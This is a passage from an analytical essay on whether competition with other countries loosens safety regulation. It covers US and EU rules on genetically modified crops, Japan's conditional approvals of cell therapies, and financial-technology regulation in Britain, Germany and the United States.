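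The office's proposals for Congress show that competitiveness can be a reason for either looser or stricter rules. One option was to let companies export drugs that American regulators had not approved. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, argued that the export ban would force it to hand its production methods to foreign partners. Opponents feared that companies would sell unsafe drugs in poor countries. In 1986 Congress allowed such exports, subject to conditions, to 21 listed countries, most of them rich. Another option was a new law on releasing engineered organisms into the environment. The office thought this law might help American companies, because they could not plan while nobody knew which rules applied.

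### The 1986 framework

The guidelines had been written for laboratories, but by the mid-1980s companies wanted to test engineered microbes and plants outdoors. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* explains that the government had to protect people and the environment from risks whose extent was still guesswork.

The White House chose to regulate biotechnology under existing statutes rather than ask for a new law. In June 1986 its Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants and animals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides and certain microbes. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, points out that when the White House proposed the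 framework in 1984, it cited no legal authority and said only that the framework would clarify the agencies' policies.

For microbes, the EPA relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law on chemicals, arguing that a living organism counted as a "chemical substance". The law required manufacturers to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, but did not require them to produce new toxicity data. Nearly half of the notices for ordinary chemicals contained no such data. To stop a product, the EPA had to act itself. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the agency had little expertise in genetics and too few staff in its toxic substances programme.

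The framework gave several agencies a defined role in overseeing products that had previously fallen between them, so it was not simply a loosening of the rules. But it probably protected the public less than a law written for living organisms, with its own testing requirements, would have. Such a law might not have passed, since Congress had already failed to pass one when public fear was highest. The Reagan administration also opposed new regulation in many industries that had nothing to do with Japan. Race rhetoric may have made the framework easier to defend, but the administration had other reasons to choose it.

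### Monsanto and the 1992 food policy

At least one company wanted more regulation. In late 1986 four executives from Monsanto, the chemical company that led the development of modified crops, visited Vice President George Bush at the White House. Leonard Guarraia, who was there, told the New York Times in 2001 that they had pressed Bush for rules even though the company had no products to sell yet. The executives thought that government checks would make people more willing to eat modified food, and that without them a frightened public might reject the technology and ruin the company's investment.

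Guarraia was speaking about 15 years later and had some reason to make Monsanto look responsible. The explanation is still plausible, because a new food depends on public trust more than an industrial chemical does. Critics suggest that the industry supported regulation to keep out smaller competitors. The industry could have had both motives, and neither depends on what Japan was doing.

By the early 1990s the administration was openly promoting biotechnology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991) reported that several governments saw it as "a key to the marketplace of the 21st century". Vice President Dan Quayle chaired the Council on Competitiveness, a White House body that reviewed regulations and pressed agencies to reduce the burden on business.

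In May 1992 Quayle announced the FDA's policy on food from new plant varieties, which treated modified crops much like conventionally bred ones. A company needed advance approval only if it added a substance that differed significantly from those already in food. Otherwise the company was responsible for the safety of its product, and consulting the FDA was voluntary. Quayle said that the United States already led the world in biotechnology and should stay ahead by resisting unnecessary regulation. His argument comes close to race rhetoric, although the policy was also meant to help farmers and food companies at home.

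The FDA had never required approval for modified food, so the policy did not repeal any such requirement. The agency was deciding how to apply an older law on food additives, and it could have treated every inserted gene as an additive that needed approval. The policy was therefore looser than a realistic alternative, but not clearly looser than what came before. European governments, by contrast, had adopted a separate law for modified organisms in 1990.

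Internal documents later released through a lawsuit reveal more about this decision than Quayle's speech does. In January 1992 Linda Kahl, an FDA compliance officer, objected that the draft treated genetic engineering and traditional breeding as the same, although the agency's technical experts believed they carried different risks. That March the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, wrote to the health secretary that the policy responded to White House interest in the safe and speedy development of the American biotechnology industry. Because Kessler was writing privately to a superior, his memo is stronger evidence of political influence than anything in the public record of the Zoox or drone decisions.

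New evidence explains the 1992 policy less well than the laboratory relaxations. Americans had not yet eaten modified crops, so there was no safety record comparable to the one for K-12. The FDA's scientific argument was that risk depends on the features of the final plant, not on the method used to create it. The National Research Council had supported this argument for field tests in 1989. Kahl's memo shows that some of the agency's own specialists did not accept that it settled the matter.

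But the memo does not show that fear of a rival changed White House policy, because the industry wanted the same change. According to the New York Times, Monsanto had by then abandoned its cautious strategy and wanted to get its products to market quickly, and the White House obliged, as it had when the company asked for rules. Officials' warnings about foreign competition stayed much the same throughout those years while Monsanto's wishes changed, so the company's interests better explain the shift in policy.

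## Modified crops in Europe and cell therapies in Japan

In the early 1990s, European officials also worried that safety rules were depriving Europe of a biotechnology industry, but within a decade its rules on modified crops were much stricter. Japan's government wanted to lead the world in another branch of biotechnology, and from 2014 it let companies sell cell therapies before showing that they worked.

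### The 1990 directive and its critics

In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), adopted Directive 90/220 on releasing genetically modified organisms. The directive covered organisms based on how they were made, whereas American agencies mainly considered the final product. A company planning a field trial had to send a risk assessment to the authority of the country where the trial would take place. To sell a product, it applied to one country's authority, and if that authority was in favour, those of the other countries had 90 days to comment. If any of them objected, the decision went to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to a vote of the member states. Even after approval, a country could provisionally ban a product that it had good reason to think was dangerous.

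Three years later the European Commission (1993) criticised these rules in a white paper on growth, competitiveness and employment. It agreed that safety regulation was necessary, partly to win public acceptance. But it reported that scientists and industry thought the rules hampered research, with "unfavourable effects on EC competitiveness". The Commission presented this as their perception rather than a measured effect.

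Regulation was only one of four handicaps it listed. Europe spent about $600 million of public money on biotechnology research, compared with more than $4 billion in the United States. Private investment was flowing abroad, and Europeans were more hostile to the technology than Americans or Japanese. US companies held 67% of biopharmaceutical patents in 1990 and European companies held 15%, but differences in funding could explain much of that gap.

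The criticism had some effect inside the Commission. According to BioWorld (1993), a Commission official told a conference in late 1993 that the regulatory environment was thawing. The European Commission's *Report on the Review of Directive 90/220/EEC* (1996) counted 747 field trials and 16 applications to sell products since the directive came into force. No product had reached the market by the ordinary route, in which no country objects. The Commission wanted to sort releases by risk and simplify the procedure for the safest, without lowering safety standards. It published this plan on 10 December 1996, just as public opinion was turning against modified food.

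### Mad cows, supermarkets and vetoes

Earlier that year the British government had announced that ten people had a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE, or "mad cow disease". The government had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and the Commission had accepted its assurances. According to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper written for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, the effect of this failure on European attitudes towards modified food is impossible to exaggerate.

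The first modified soybeans arrived from the United States a few months later. They made up about 2% of the American harvest, but they came unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. European retailers demanded separate supplies, and Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth organised opposition. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, dropped modified soya from a range of its products, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands. In 1998 Monsanto spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France. During the advertising campaign, the share of British consumers who viewed modified food negatively rose from 44% to 51%.

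Supermarkets could keep modified crops out of much of the market without any change in the law, and governments could block the rest. Denmark and Austria had already opposed a modified oilseed rape that Britain wanted to approve. France had been one of the technology's strongest supporters, but the Green Party joined its government after the 1997 election. The new environment minister, Dominique Voynet, refused written consent for two products already approved.

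In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers backed a moratorium. It had no legal basis, but enough governments withheld their support to stop new approvals. Murphy and Levidow write in *Introduction* that politicians made clear it would last until new legislation had restored public confidence. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that the EU approved no new modified crops or foods between 1998 and 2004, even though scientists generally agreed that the products were safe.

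Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive during the moratorium. It required companies to monitor their products after sale and limited approvals to ten years before renewal. Two regulations in 2003 tightened labelling rules and required companies to trace modified ingredients through the supply chain. The moratorium ended on 19 May 2004, when the Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn made by Syngenta. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that member states had failed to agree on the corn's safety.

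Producers' interests do not explain this outcome. European biotechnology companies such as Novartis and Zeneca wanted the lightest rules they could get, and large farming interests in France and Britain favoured modified seeds. Protection against imports is a more plausible motive, but European farmers gained little from the restrictions and may have paid more for animal feed. The American share of European maize imports did fall from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, but Europe grew nearly all the maize it needed and very little soya. Supermarkets, also incumbents, did want to avoid modified ingredients, but mainly because their customers did.

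New evidence about the crops does not explain the tightening either. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it showed that officials could be badly wrong when they called a food safe, which was a reason to trust their other assurances less. Regulators had not lost staff or legal powers. The best explanation, which is not among the four, is public distrust combined with a procedure that let a minority of governments block approvals. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, likewise attributes the tightening to controversies that broke out in several countries at almost the same time.

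The competitiveness argument had powerful supporters throughout. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, often warned that restrictive policies were harming Europe's biotechnology industry, but the rules still tightened. This is strong evidence that such an argument can fail even when the main producers agree with it.

### Gene-edited plants

Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations in plants, and Directive 2001/18 exempts crops made this way from its rules on genetically modified organisms. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer mutation techniques were not exempt. A plant with one small, deliberate change therefore faced much stricter rules than a plant with many random ones.

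The member states asked for a study, and in July 2023 the Commission proposed a new law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 17 June 2026. A post on Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to EU rules on modified organisms in three decades. According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until then.

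The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two methods. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from plants that breeders could already cross with the one being modified. The law divides the resulting plants into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Plants with genes from species they cannot cross with |
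|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Authorities check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and approval, with data requirements adapted to the plant | Full risk assessment and approval |
| Label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countries may ban cultivation under the rules on modified organisms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming | No | No | No |

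Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. A targeted change may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, or delete any number. A gene's protein-coding sequence may contain no more than three such changes. Longer insertions must come from the breeders' usual gene pool and generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. A plant may have at most 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, could have up to 120.

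Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide belong in category 2, however small the change. Herbicide tolerance can lead farmers to spray more, and insecticides can kill pollinators.

The scientific argument is that a mutation carries the same risk whether an editing tool or a natural process caused it. In several opinions from 2012 onwards, the EU's food safety authority found that new hazards could arise when developers rearranged genetic sequences, and the law keeps most plants with such rearrangements out of category 1. Another argument is that inspectors cannot enforce the old rules by testing food if an edited plant has exactly the same DNA sequence as a conventional one, because no laboratory test can tell them apart.

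The limits count genetic changes but don't measure their effects. This is a weakness because a single deletion can alter a plant's chemistry more than a dozen harmless substitutions. Ordinary food law provides some protection, because food whose composition has changed significantly still needs a separate safety assessment. Conventional breeding can also cause large changes, but the law assumes that conventional breeding's record of safe use carries over to edited plants.

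Supporters also argued that the old rules put Europe at a disadvantage. According to its preamble, the law aims to "enhance the competitiveness" of European farming and food production on the world market. When negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, the Commission spoke of "levelling the international playing field", in a statement republished in AgroSpectrum's *Innovative new genomic techniques (NGTs) to enhance agricultural sustainability and competitiveness*. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the final law a landmark, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

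Seed companies got much of what they wanted. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes the law as a model that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long sought. But the industry also wanted looser rules in the 1990s and did not get them, so its wishes alone do not explain why it succeeded this time.

The law's limits suggest that evidence mattered a great deal. The law denies the easier route to crops with herbicide tolerance or insect resistance, the traits that made modified crops a commercial success elsewhere. It also excludes animals and microbes because scientists know less about editing them. A law designed only to help European companies compete would probably have included more of these products. The exclusions may also reflect what the public would accept, since herbicides are unpopular however the crops are bred.

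Scientific evidence explains the lack of food labels less well. Seed must carry a label, and a public database will list every category 1 plant, so the food industry could have passed the information on to shoppers without laboratory tests. The campaign group SAFE told AgNavigator that negotiators had dropped key safeguards proposed by members of the European Parliament. Campaigners also fear that patents will strengthen the largest seed companies. Most likely, scientific findings made the change defensible and largely determined which plants qualified, while industry pressure and worries about competitiveness made governments willing to act and not to require food labels.

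### Japan's conditional approvals

Japan eased its rules earlier, and more openly to help an industry, regenerative medicine, which tries to repair the body with living cells. Japan has been especially strong in induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), ordinary cells that scientists reprogramme so that they can develop into many other types. Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues at Kyoto University first made them, from mouse cells, in 2006.

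Two Japanese laws took effect in November 2014. One regulates clinics that offer regenerative treatments, and the other lets companies apply for conditional, time-limited approval. As *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* explains, a company must demonstrate safety but needs only a reasonable expectation that the product works. It can then sell the treatment for an initial fixed period of up to seven years while it collects more data. After that, regulators grant full approval or the product leaves the market.

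This loosened the rule because products that would previously have been rejected for lack of evidence could now be sold. A requirement to prove benefit is also a safety rule in practice, because patients who receive a useless treatment bear its risks without any benefit and may give up a better one.

*Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government created the system as part of its economic growth policy, so that Japan could lead the world in the field. The paper also lists the evidence behind the first four regenerative and gene therapies to use the system.

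| Product and use | Conditional approval | Main evidence at the time | Status in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet, severe heart failure | September 2015 | 7 patients, no control group; heart function unchanged in 5 and worse in 2 | Off the market |
| Stemirac, spinal cord injury | December 2018 | 12 of 13 patients improved; no control group | Still conditional |
| Collategene, blocked arteries in the legs | March 2019 | Small trial with a placebo group, and another without | Off the market |
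| Delytact, malignant brain tumours | June 2021 | 12 of 13 patients survived a year; no control group | Still conditional |

Terumo's HeartSheet was a sheet of cells grown from the patient's own muscle, which surgeons placed on the heart. None of the seven patients in the trial had better heart function after 26 weeks, measured by how much blood the heart pumped with each beat. The trial was also too small to establish safety. None had a serious heart rhythm disturbance, but even if the true risk had been 35%, there would have been about a 5% chance of no cases among seven people.

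The government nevertheless expected the product to work, and public health insurance covered it at a price of 14.76 million yen (about $99,000). Terumo had five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 others. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*, and the ministry granted another three years. According to the same article, patients who paid part of the cost were subsidising the company's research.

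Terumo eventually submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 controls. The treatment had neither delayed death from heart disease nor improved heart function. In July 2024, almost nine years after the first approval, the health ministry announced that HeartSheet did not qualify for full approval, and Terumo stopped selling it the next day.

Collategene, a gene therapy intended to grow new blood vessels, started with better evidence. In one group of patients, pain improved in 8 of the 16 who received it and 2 of the 8 who received a placebo. If the therapy did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large in its favour about 23% of the time. The result for leg ulcers was stronger. They improved in all 11 treated patients and 2 of the 5 on placebo, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. But the post-approval study did not confirm a benefit, and the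 company withdrew the product.

Hakariya and colleagues think regulators judged HeartSheet's final data fairly and the second stage of the scheme worked as intended, but they doubt the product should have passed the first stage. The ministry did not publish dedicated guidance on the scheme until March 2024, almost ten years after the scheme began. Hakariya and colleagues recommend that companies start their confirmatory trials before they receive conditional approval, as the United States has required in some cases.

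The scheme has continued to grow. PMDA, the agency that reviews medical products for the ministry, lists a July 2024 conditional approval for Akuugo, a cell therapy for brain injury. On 6 March 2026 the ministry conditionally approved the world's first two treatments made from iPS cells, according to Adnkronos' *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). Cuorips' ReHeart is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure, and Sumitomo Pharma's Amchepry replaces nerve cells lost in Parkinson's disease.

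ReHeart comes from the same group at Osaka University as HeartSheet, and its trial had eight patients, one more than HeartSheet's. It may still work better, because it is made of heart muscle cells instead of cells from other muscles. After the approvals, JST, the government's science and technology agency, wrote that Japan was "ahead of the rest of the world" in making regenerative medicine part of standard care. Japan is ahead in allowing these treatments to be sold, although it is not yet known whether they work.

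Of all the changes considered so far, this one fits a competitive motive best. Leading the world was an aim of the policy from the start. New evidence cannot explain the rule, since its purpose was to allow sales before the evidence was complete, and nothing suggests that regulators asked for it because they were short of staff. But Japanese companies and university laboratories also stood to gain, and the government may have wanted a new industry badly enough to act even without public talk of rivals. The United States has allowed early approval of some drugs for serious diseases since 1992, largely to help patients who could not wait. Japan might therefore have adopted some form of conditional approval anyway, though perhaps not one loose enough for HeartSheet to be approved.

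### Why the argument worked in one place and failed in the other

The two cases put different people at risk. Nearly everyone in Europe might eat modified soya, which offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Japan's scheme affected a small number of very ill people, many of whom had no other treatment and wanted access. Politicians had little to fear from consumers if they blocked a new food, but might have had to answer to patients if they blocked a heart therapy.

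Decisions were also easier to block in Europe, where fifteen governments had a say in approvals, than in Japan, where one health ministry decided. Several of the European governments had voters or coalition partners who opposed modified crops. Institutions made a similar difference in Weir's study of Keynesian economics. With only two cases and so many differences between them, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered most. BSE alone may have been enough, since the Commission was still planning to simplify its rules when the crisis began.

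### The American warning about China

In the United States, the race argument has returned, this time about China rather than Japan. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned in April 2025 that China was moving towards dominance and that America had only a few years to respond. It recommended at least $15 billion of public spending over five years, simpler routes to market, and exemptions for familiar products. The clearest legal change that followed was a restriction on Chinese suppliers. In December 2025 Congress included a version of the BIOSECURE Act in its annual defence law, limiting federal purchases and contracts that involve certain foreign biotechnology companies. This resembles the restrictions on Chinese drones and did not ease any safety rule. Crop rules had already become stricter for an unrelated reason, after a federal court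 in December 2024 struck down a 2020 regulation that had exempted many modified plants from review by the Department of Agriculture. Concern about China therefore explains the supplier restrictions well, but by the end of 2025 it had not led to a comparable loosening of safety rules.

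## Financial technology in Britain, Germany, the United States and China

Safety rules in finance protect people's money. Some require a firm to keep customers' funds separate from its own, so that customers can get them back if the firm fails. Others punish fraud and require companies to publish honest accounts. Capital rules make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators also try to prevent runs, in which one failure frightens other firms' customers into withdrawing their money all at once.

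The race argument is more plausible for finance than for vehicles or crops. A payments company has no factories to leave behind, and its product is much the same everywhere. These are two of the conditions under which Spar and Yoffie expected firms to lead countries to weaken their rules. Because almost all banks look sound in a boom, the damage from a looser rule can also take years to appear.

### Britain's competitiveness duty

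Britain provides a rough before-and-after test because Parliament wrote competitiveness into the financial regulator's legal duties, removed it after the 2008 crisis, and restored it in 2023.

| Period | Regulator | Competitiveness in its legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2013 | Financial Services Authority (FSA) | A factor to consider, ranking below the regulator's objectives |
| 2013–2023 | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | None |
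| Since August 2023 | FCA and PRA | A secondary objective |

In the first period, politicians wanted light regulation. Tony Blair complained in 2005 that perfectly respectable companies saw the Financial Services Authority (FSA) as a huge obstacle to business. The FSA's 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland listed political pressure for light regulation and concern for London's competitive position among the reasons for its weak supervision. The Treasury, under a new government, had already concluded in 2010 that excessive concern for competitiveness contributed to the regulatory failure. Each could use this explanation to shift blame, the FSA to politicians and the new government to its predecessor.

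The legal duty probably mattered less than the general mood. The United States also had a severe banking crisis, though its bank regulators had no such duty. American politicians had also used the race argument. A January 2007 report commissioned by New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that New York was losing financial business to London, partly because of heavier regulation. The FSA also had staffing problems. Its own review of Northern Rock, the bank that suffered a run in 2007, found high staff turnover and too few people assigned to the bank.

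Parliament then replaced the FSA with two bodies. GlobalCapital's *FCA and PRA's growth objective is not fit for purpose* explains that the FCA makes sure firms treat customers well, and the PRA, under the Bank of England, keeps them financially sound. Over the next few years, rules became much stricter in Britain, as in most rich countries, because the crisis had shown how large the hazard was.

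Removing the competitiveness duty did not protect the regulators from political pressure either. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, declined to renew the contract of the FCA's chief executive, Martin Wheatley, whom many banks considered too aggressive. The FCA could also be lax without the duty. London Capital & Finance, an investment firm that collapsed in 2019, owed about £237 million to about 11,600 people. The official inquiry found that the FCA had failed to supervise it properly, partly because staff lacked the training to spot warning signs in its accounts.

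The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* restored competitiveness as a regulatory duty, in a stronger form. The FCA must now, "so far as reasonably possible", act in a way that advances the international competitiveness and long-term growth of the British economy, and the PRA has an equivalent duty. Both regulators must stay aligned with international standards. The duty ranks below consumer protection and financial soundness. According to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, it applies only when the FCA is advancing its primary objectives.

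Several rules have loosened since then, and the regulators have been fairly open about why.

- Capital: in January 2025 the PRA postponed the last part of the international bank capital standards, known as Basel 3.1, from January 2026 to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would adopt them, as well as competitiveness and growth.
- Share listings: in July 2024 the FCA dropped the requirement for shareholders to vote on many large transactions. It acknowledged that the new rules allowed greater risk.
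- Bankers' bonuses: in October 2023 the regulators abolished a cap inherited from the European Union. The Bank of England had criticised the cap for years, arguing that banks got round it by raising salaries, which they cannot cut in a downturn.

The Basel delay is the best British evidence that competition with other countries affects a safety rule. The PRA named the United States when it explained the delay, and it changed only the date. But it was responding to what American regulators were doing, and it might have waited for them even without any race rhetoric. The stakes were also modest, because the PRA expected the new standards to raise the main capital requirement of large British banks by less than 1% on average.

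Britain's fraud refund rules bear more directly on financial technology. From October 2024, payment companies had to refund customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned to cap refunds at £415,000 but lowered the cap to £85,000 shortly before the scheme began. Payment companies had warned that large refunds could bankrupt small firms. The lower cap still covered more than 99% of cases. The scheme also gave customers more protection than before, so the regulator weakened its proposal rather than an existing rule.

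Britain's regulators have not always given the industry what it wants. In 2025 the Treasury tried to intervene in a Supreme Court case about hidden commissions on car loans because it worried that large payouts would damage Britain's reputation as a place to do business. The court refused permission and later decided most of the case in the lenders' favour. The FCA still proposed a compensation scheme that it expected to cost lenders about £11 billion.

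Some firms want the objective to have more force. The banking association UK Finance (2025) asked for independent assessments of how the 2023 law was being implemented. TheCityUK, another industry body, reports in *Advancing international competitiveness and economic growth* that the Treasury and the regulators agreed in December 2023 to publish extra performance measures. The FCA also reports on the objective every year. These reports could matter more than the wording of the duty because they make slow approvals visible. If Carpenter is right about reputation, that should make a regulator less cautious.

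### The regulatory sandbox

In June 2016 the FCA opened the world's first regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test new financial products on real customers under supervision and adjusted rules. This was midway through the decade in which the FCA had no competitiveness duty. Osborne had been saying since 2014 that Britain should lead the world in financial technology, but the FCA could justify the programme by its separate duty to promote competition between firms for the benefit of consumers.

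To enter the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a company had to show that its product was new, might help consumers and needed a live test. The FCA could then grant a limited licence, explain how its rules applied, or waive a rule that was unduly burdensome, but it could not waive national or EU law. Tests usually lasted about six months and involved a small number of customers, and companies had to plan how to compensate those customers for losses. Of the 69 firms that applied to the first round, the FCA accepted 24, and 18 of those ran tests. The sandbox therefore gave most of these firms either a small, supervised exemption or none.

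It is fairly clear that Britain's regulatory sandbox helped the companies that entered it. Because firms entered in successive rounds, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) could compare those already inside with those not yet admitted. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50% in relative terms, which would take a 10% chance to 15%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to file patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found signs of benefits beyond the companies that took part.

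Neither result measures safety, since a firm can survive and attract capital while overcharging its customers. Investors may have funded firms because the FCA had examined their products, in which case the sandbox worked by providing supervision. They may also have liked the lower cost of complying with the rules. To learn whether the adjusted rules caused harm, researchers would need to compare complaints, fraud losses and compensation claims for products that went through the sandbox with those for similar products that did not. More than fifty countries have copied the programme, and the best evidence for doing so is about funding.

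### Wirecard

Wirecard, a card payment processor based near Munich, was the technology success German politicians had hoped for. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank in the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 largest listed companies. From January 2019 the Financial Times published evidence that staff in Singapore had faked transactions, and Wirecard's share price fell sharply.

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. On 18 February 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months, citing a threat to market confidence. It had never before done this for a single company. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's allegation that it was the target of an extortion attempt. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers.

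In June 2020 Wirecard's auditors could not confirm that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet, existed, and the company filed for insolvency within days. The European Commission then asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, to review what had gone wrong. The review covered January 2015 to August 2020 but dealt only with the supervision of Wirecard's financial reports, according to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* (2020). The investors' group BETTER FINANCE (2020) regretted that ESMA had not examined how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings. ESMA had also issued a favourable opinion on the short-selling ban in 2019, so it was not a neutral judge of that decision.

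Weak powers explain much of the failure. BaFin supervised Wirecard's small banking subsidiary but treated the group as a technology company. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), was responsible for examining listed companies' accounts first. It had about 15 employees and no power to search offices or compel evidence. BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard in February 2019 and was still waiting for the result when the company collapsed. According to EU Reporter, ESMA found other problems, including poor coordination between teams inside BaFin and confidentiality rules that may have stopped BaFin and FREP from sharing information.

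These weaknesses cannot explain the short-selling ban, since BaFin had the power to restrict trading and used it against Wirecard's critics. One explanation is that BaFin was protecting a national champion. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) criticised BaFin's lack of independence from companies and government. It found a heightened risk that the finance ministry would influence BaFin, which reported to the ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. During a visit to Beijing in September 2019, months after the first allegations, Chancellor Angela Merkel also raised Wirecard's plans to enter the Chinese market.

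ESMA found a risk of influence but did not prove that a minister ordered anything. BaFin had also investigated short sellers after a critical report on Wirecard in 2016, two years before the company joined the DAX. Its suspicion of short sellers therefore predated Wirecard's status as a champion, and may have come from a belief that such reports were usually attempts to manipulate the market. Most likely, divided powers delayed the examination of Wirecard's accounts, while BaFin's suspicion of short sellers, made easier by the company's prestige, led it to investigate the wrong people.

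Race rhetoric in the strict sense had little to do with it, since nobody seems to have argued publicly that Germany should enforce accounting law less strictly to keep another country from getting ahead. But pride in a domestic technology company may have had a similar effect. After the collapse, a 2021 law tightened the rules by giving BaFin its own powers to investigate company accounts, ending FREP's role and barring BaFin's staff from trading shares in the companies it oversees.

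### A federal charter that nobody used

American states license and supervise most lenders and payment companies that are not banks, so a company that wants to operate nationally may need dozens of licences. In July 2018 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, offered financial technology companies a national charter even if they took no deposits. The charter would have overridden state licensing and many state limits on interest rates, including New York's, which make it a crime to charge more than 25% on most loans.

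New York's financial regulator and CSBS, the state regulators' association, both sued. In October 2019 a federal judge agreed with New York that the OCC could not charter a bank that took no deposits. An appeals court overturned the ruling in June 2021 without settling whether the OCC had that authority, because no company had yet applied and New York had therefore suffered no harm. The long lawsuit deterred applicants, and no company ever operated under the charter.

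State regulators stood to lose the fees that licensed companies pay them, but they were also defending limits that protect borrowers. The OCC had argued mainly that a national charter would give consumers more choice and companies one set of rules. It said little about foreign rivals, so the charter is an example of an attempt to loosen rules that failed without much race rhetoric on either side.

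In October 2019, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook's planned digital currency, Libra, would extend America's financial leadership, and that China was moving quickly to launch something similar. Legislators and regulators from both parties remained hostile, and the project closed in early 2022. Worries about money laundering and Facebook's handling of personal data outweighed the warning about China.

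### What the GENIUS Act added and lifted

Libra was an early plan for a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer takes a customer's dollar, invests it in something safe, and promises to pay it back on demand. If customers doubt that the reserves exist, they may all ask for their money at once. In 2021 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined Tether, the largest issuer, $41 million after finding that it had held enough dollars to back its tokens on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month sample. In March 2023 another large stablecoin, USDC, briefly fell to about 88 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in a failed bank.

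The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, was the first federal law on stablecoins.

| Duties added | Duties lifted or ruled out |
|---|---|
| Hold at least one dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens | Securities and commodities law no longer covers stablecoins from approved issuers |
| Publish the reserves every month, with a check by an accounting firm | Ordinary bank capital ratios do not apply, and regulators write lighter, tailored ones |
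| Publish a policy for redeeming tokens and follow it | Federally approved issuers do not need state money-transmission licences |
| Comply with laws against money laundering | Regulators generally cannot make a bank count tokens it holds for customers as its own liabilities |
| Put token holders ahead of other creditors if the issuer fails | |
| Pay no interest to token holders, and never suggest that the government insures the tokens | |

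The law tightened requirements for most issuers, since no federal rule had specified what reserves they must hold. Its exemptions still matter because commodities law, which the CFTC used to fine Tether, will no longer apply to approved issuers, so their customers will depend on how well banking regulators enforce the new duties. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC's detailed rules take effect on 18 January 2027. They cover reserves, redemption, audits, custody and capital, but leave money laundering to a separate rule.

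Race rhetoric was prominent in this case. Trump had promised to make America the crypto capital of the world, and supporters of the law argued that dollar stablecoins would keep the dollar dominant. This argument helped to speed up a new rule rather than remove an existing one. Issuers also wanted a law because banks and large companies were reluctant to use an unregulated token, much as Monsanto had once wanted government checks on modified food. Rhetoric and commercial interest both supported the law, and it is hard to tell how far it would have got on either alone.

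### Who may pay interest

Banks and crypto companies fought hardest over the ban on interest. An issuer earns about 3.5% a year on its reserves, or about $35 on $1,000 of tokens. If customers could collect that money, many might move their savings out of bank accounts that pay almost nothing. Banks argued that they would then have less to lend, and that savers would hold tokens without deposit insurance. Both points are reasonable, but banks are also incumbents who profit from a strict rule, because the ban protects them from a competitor.

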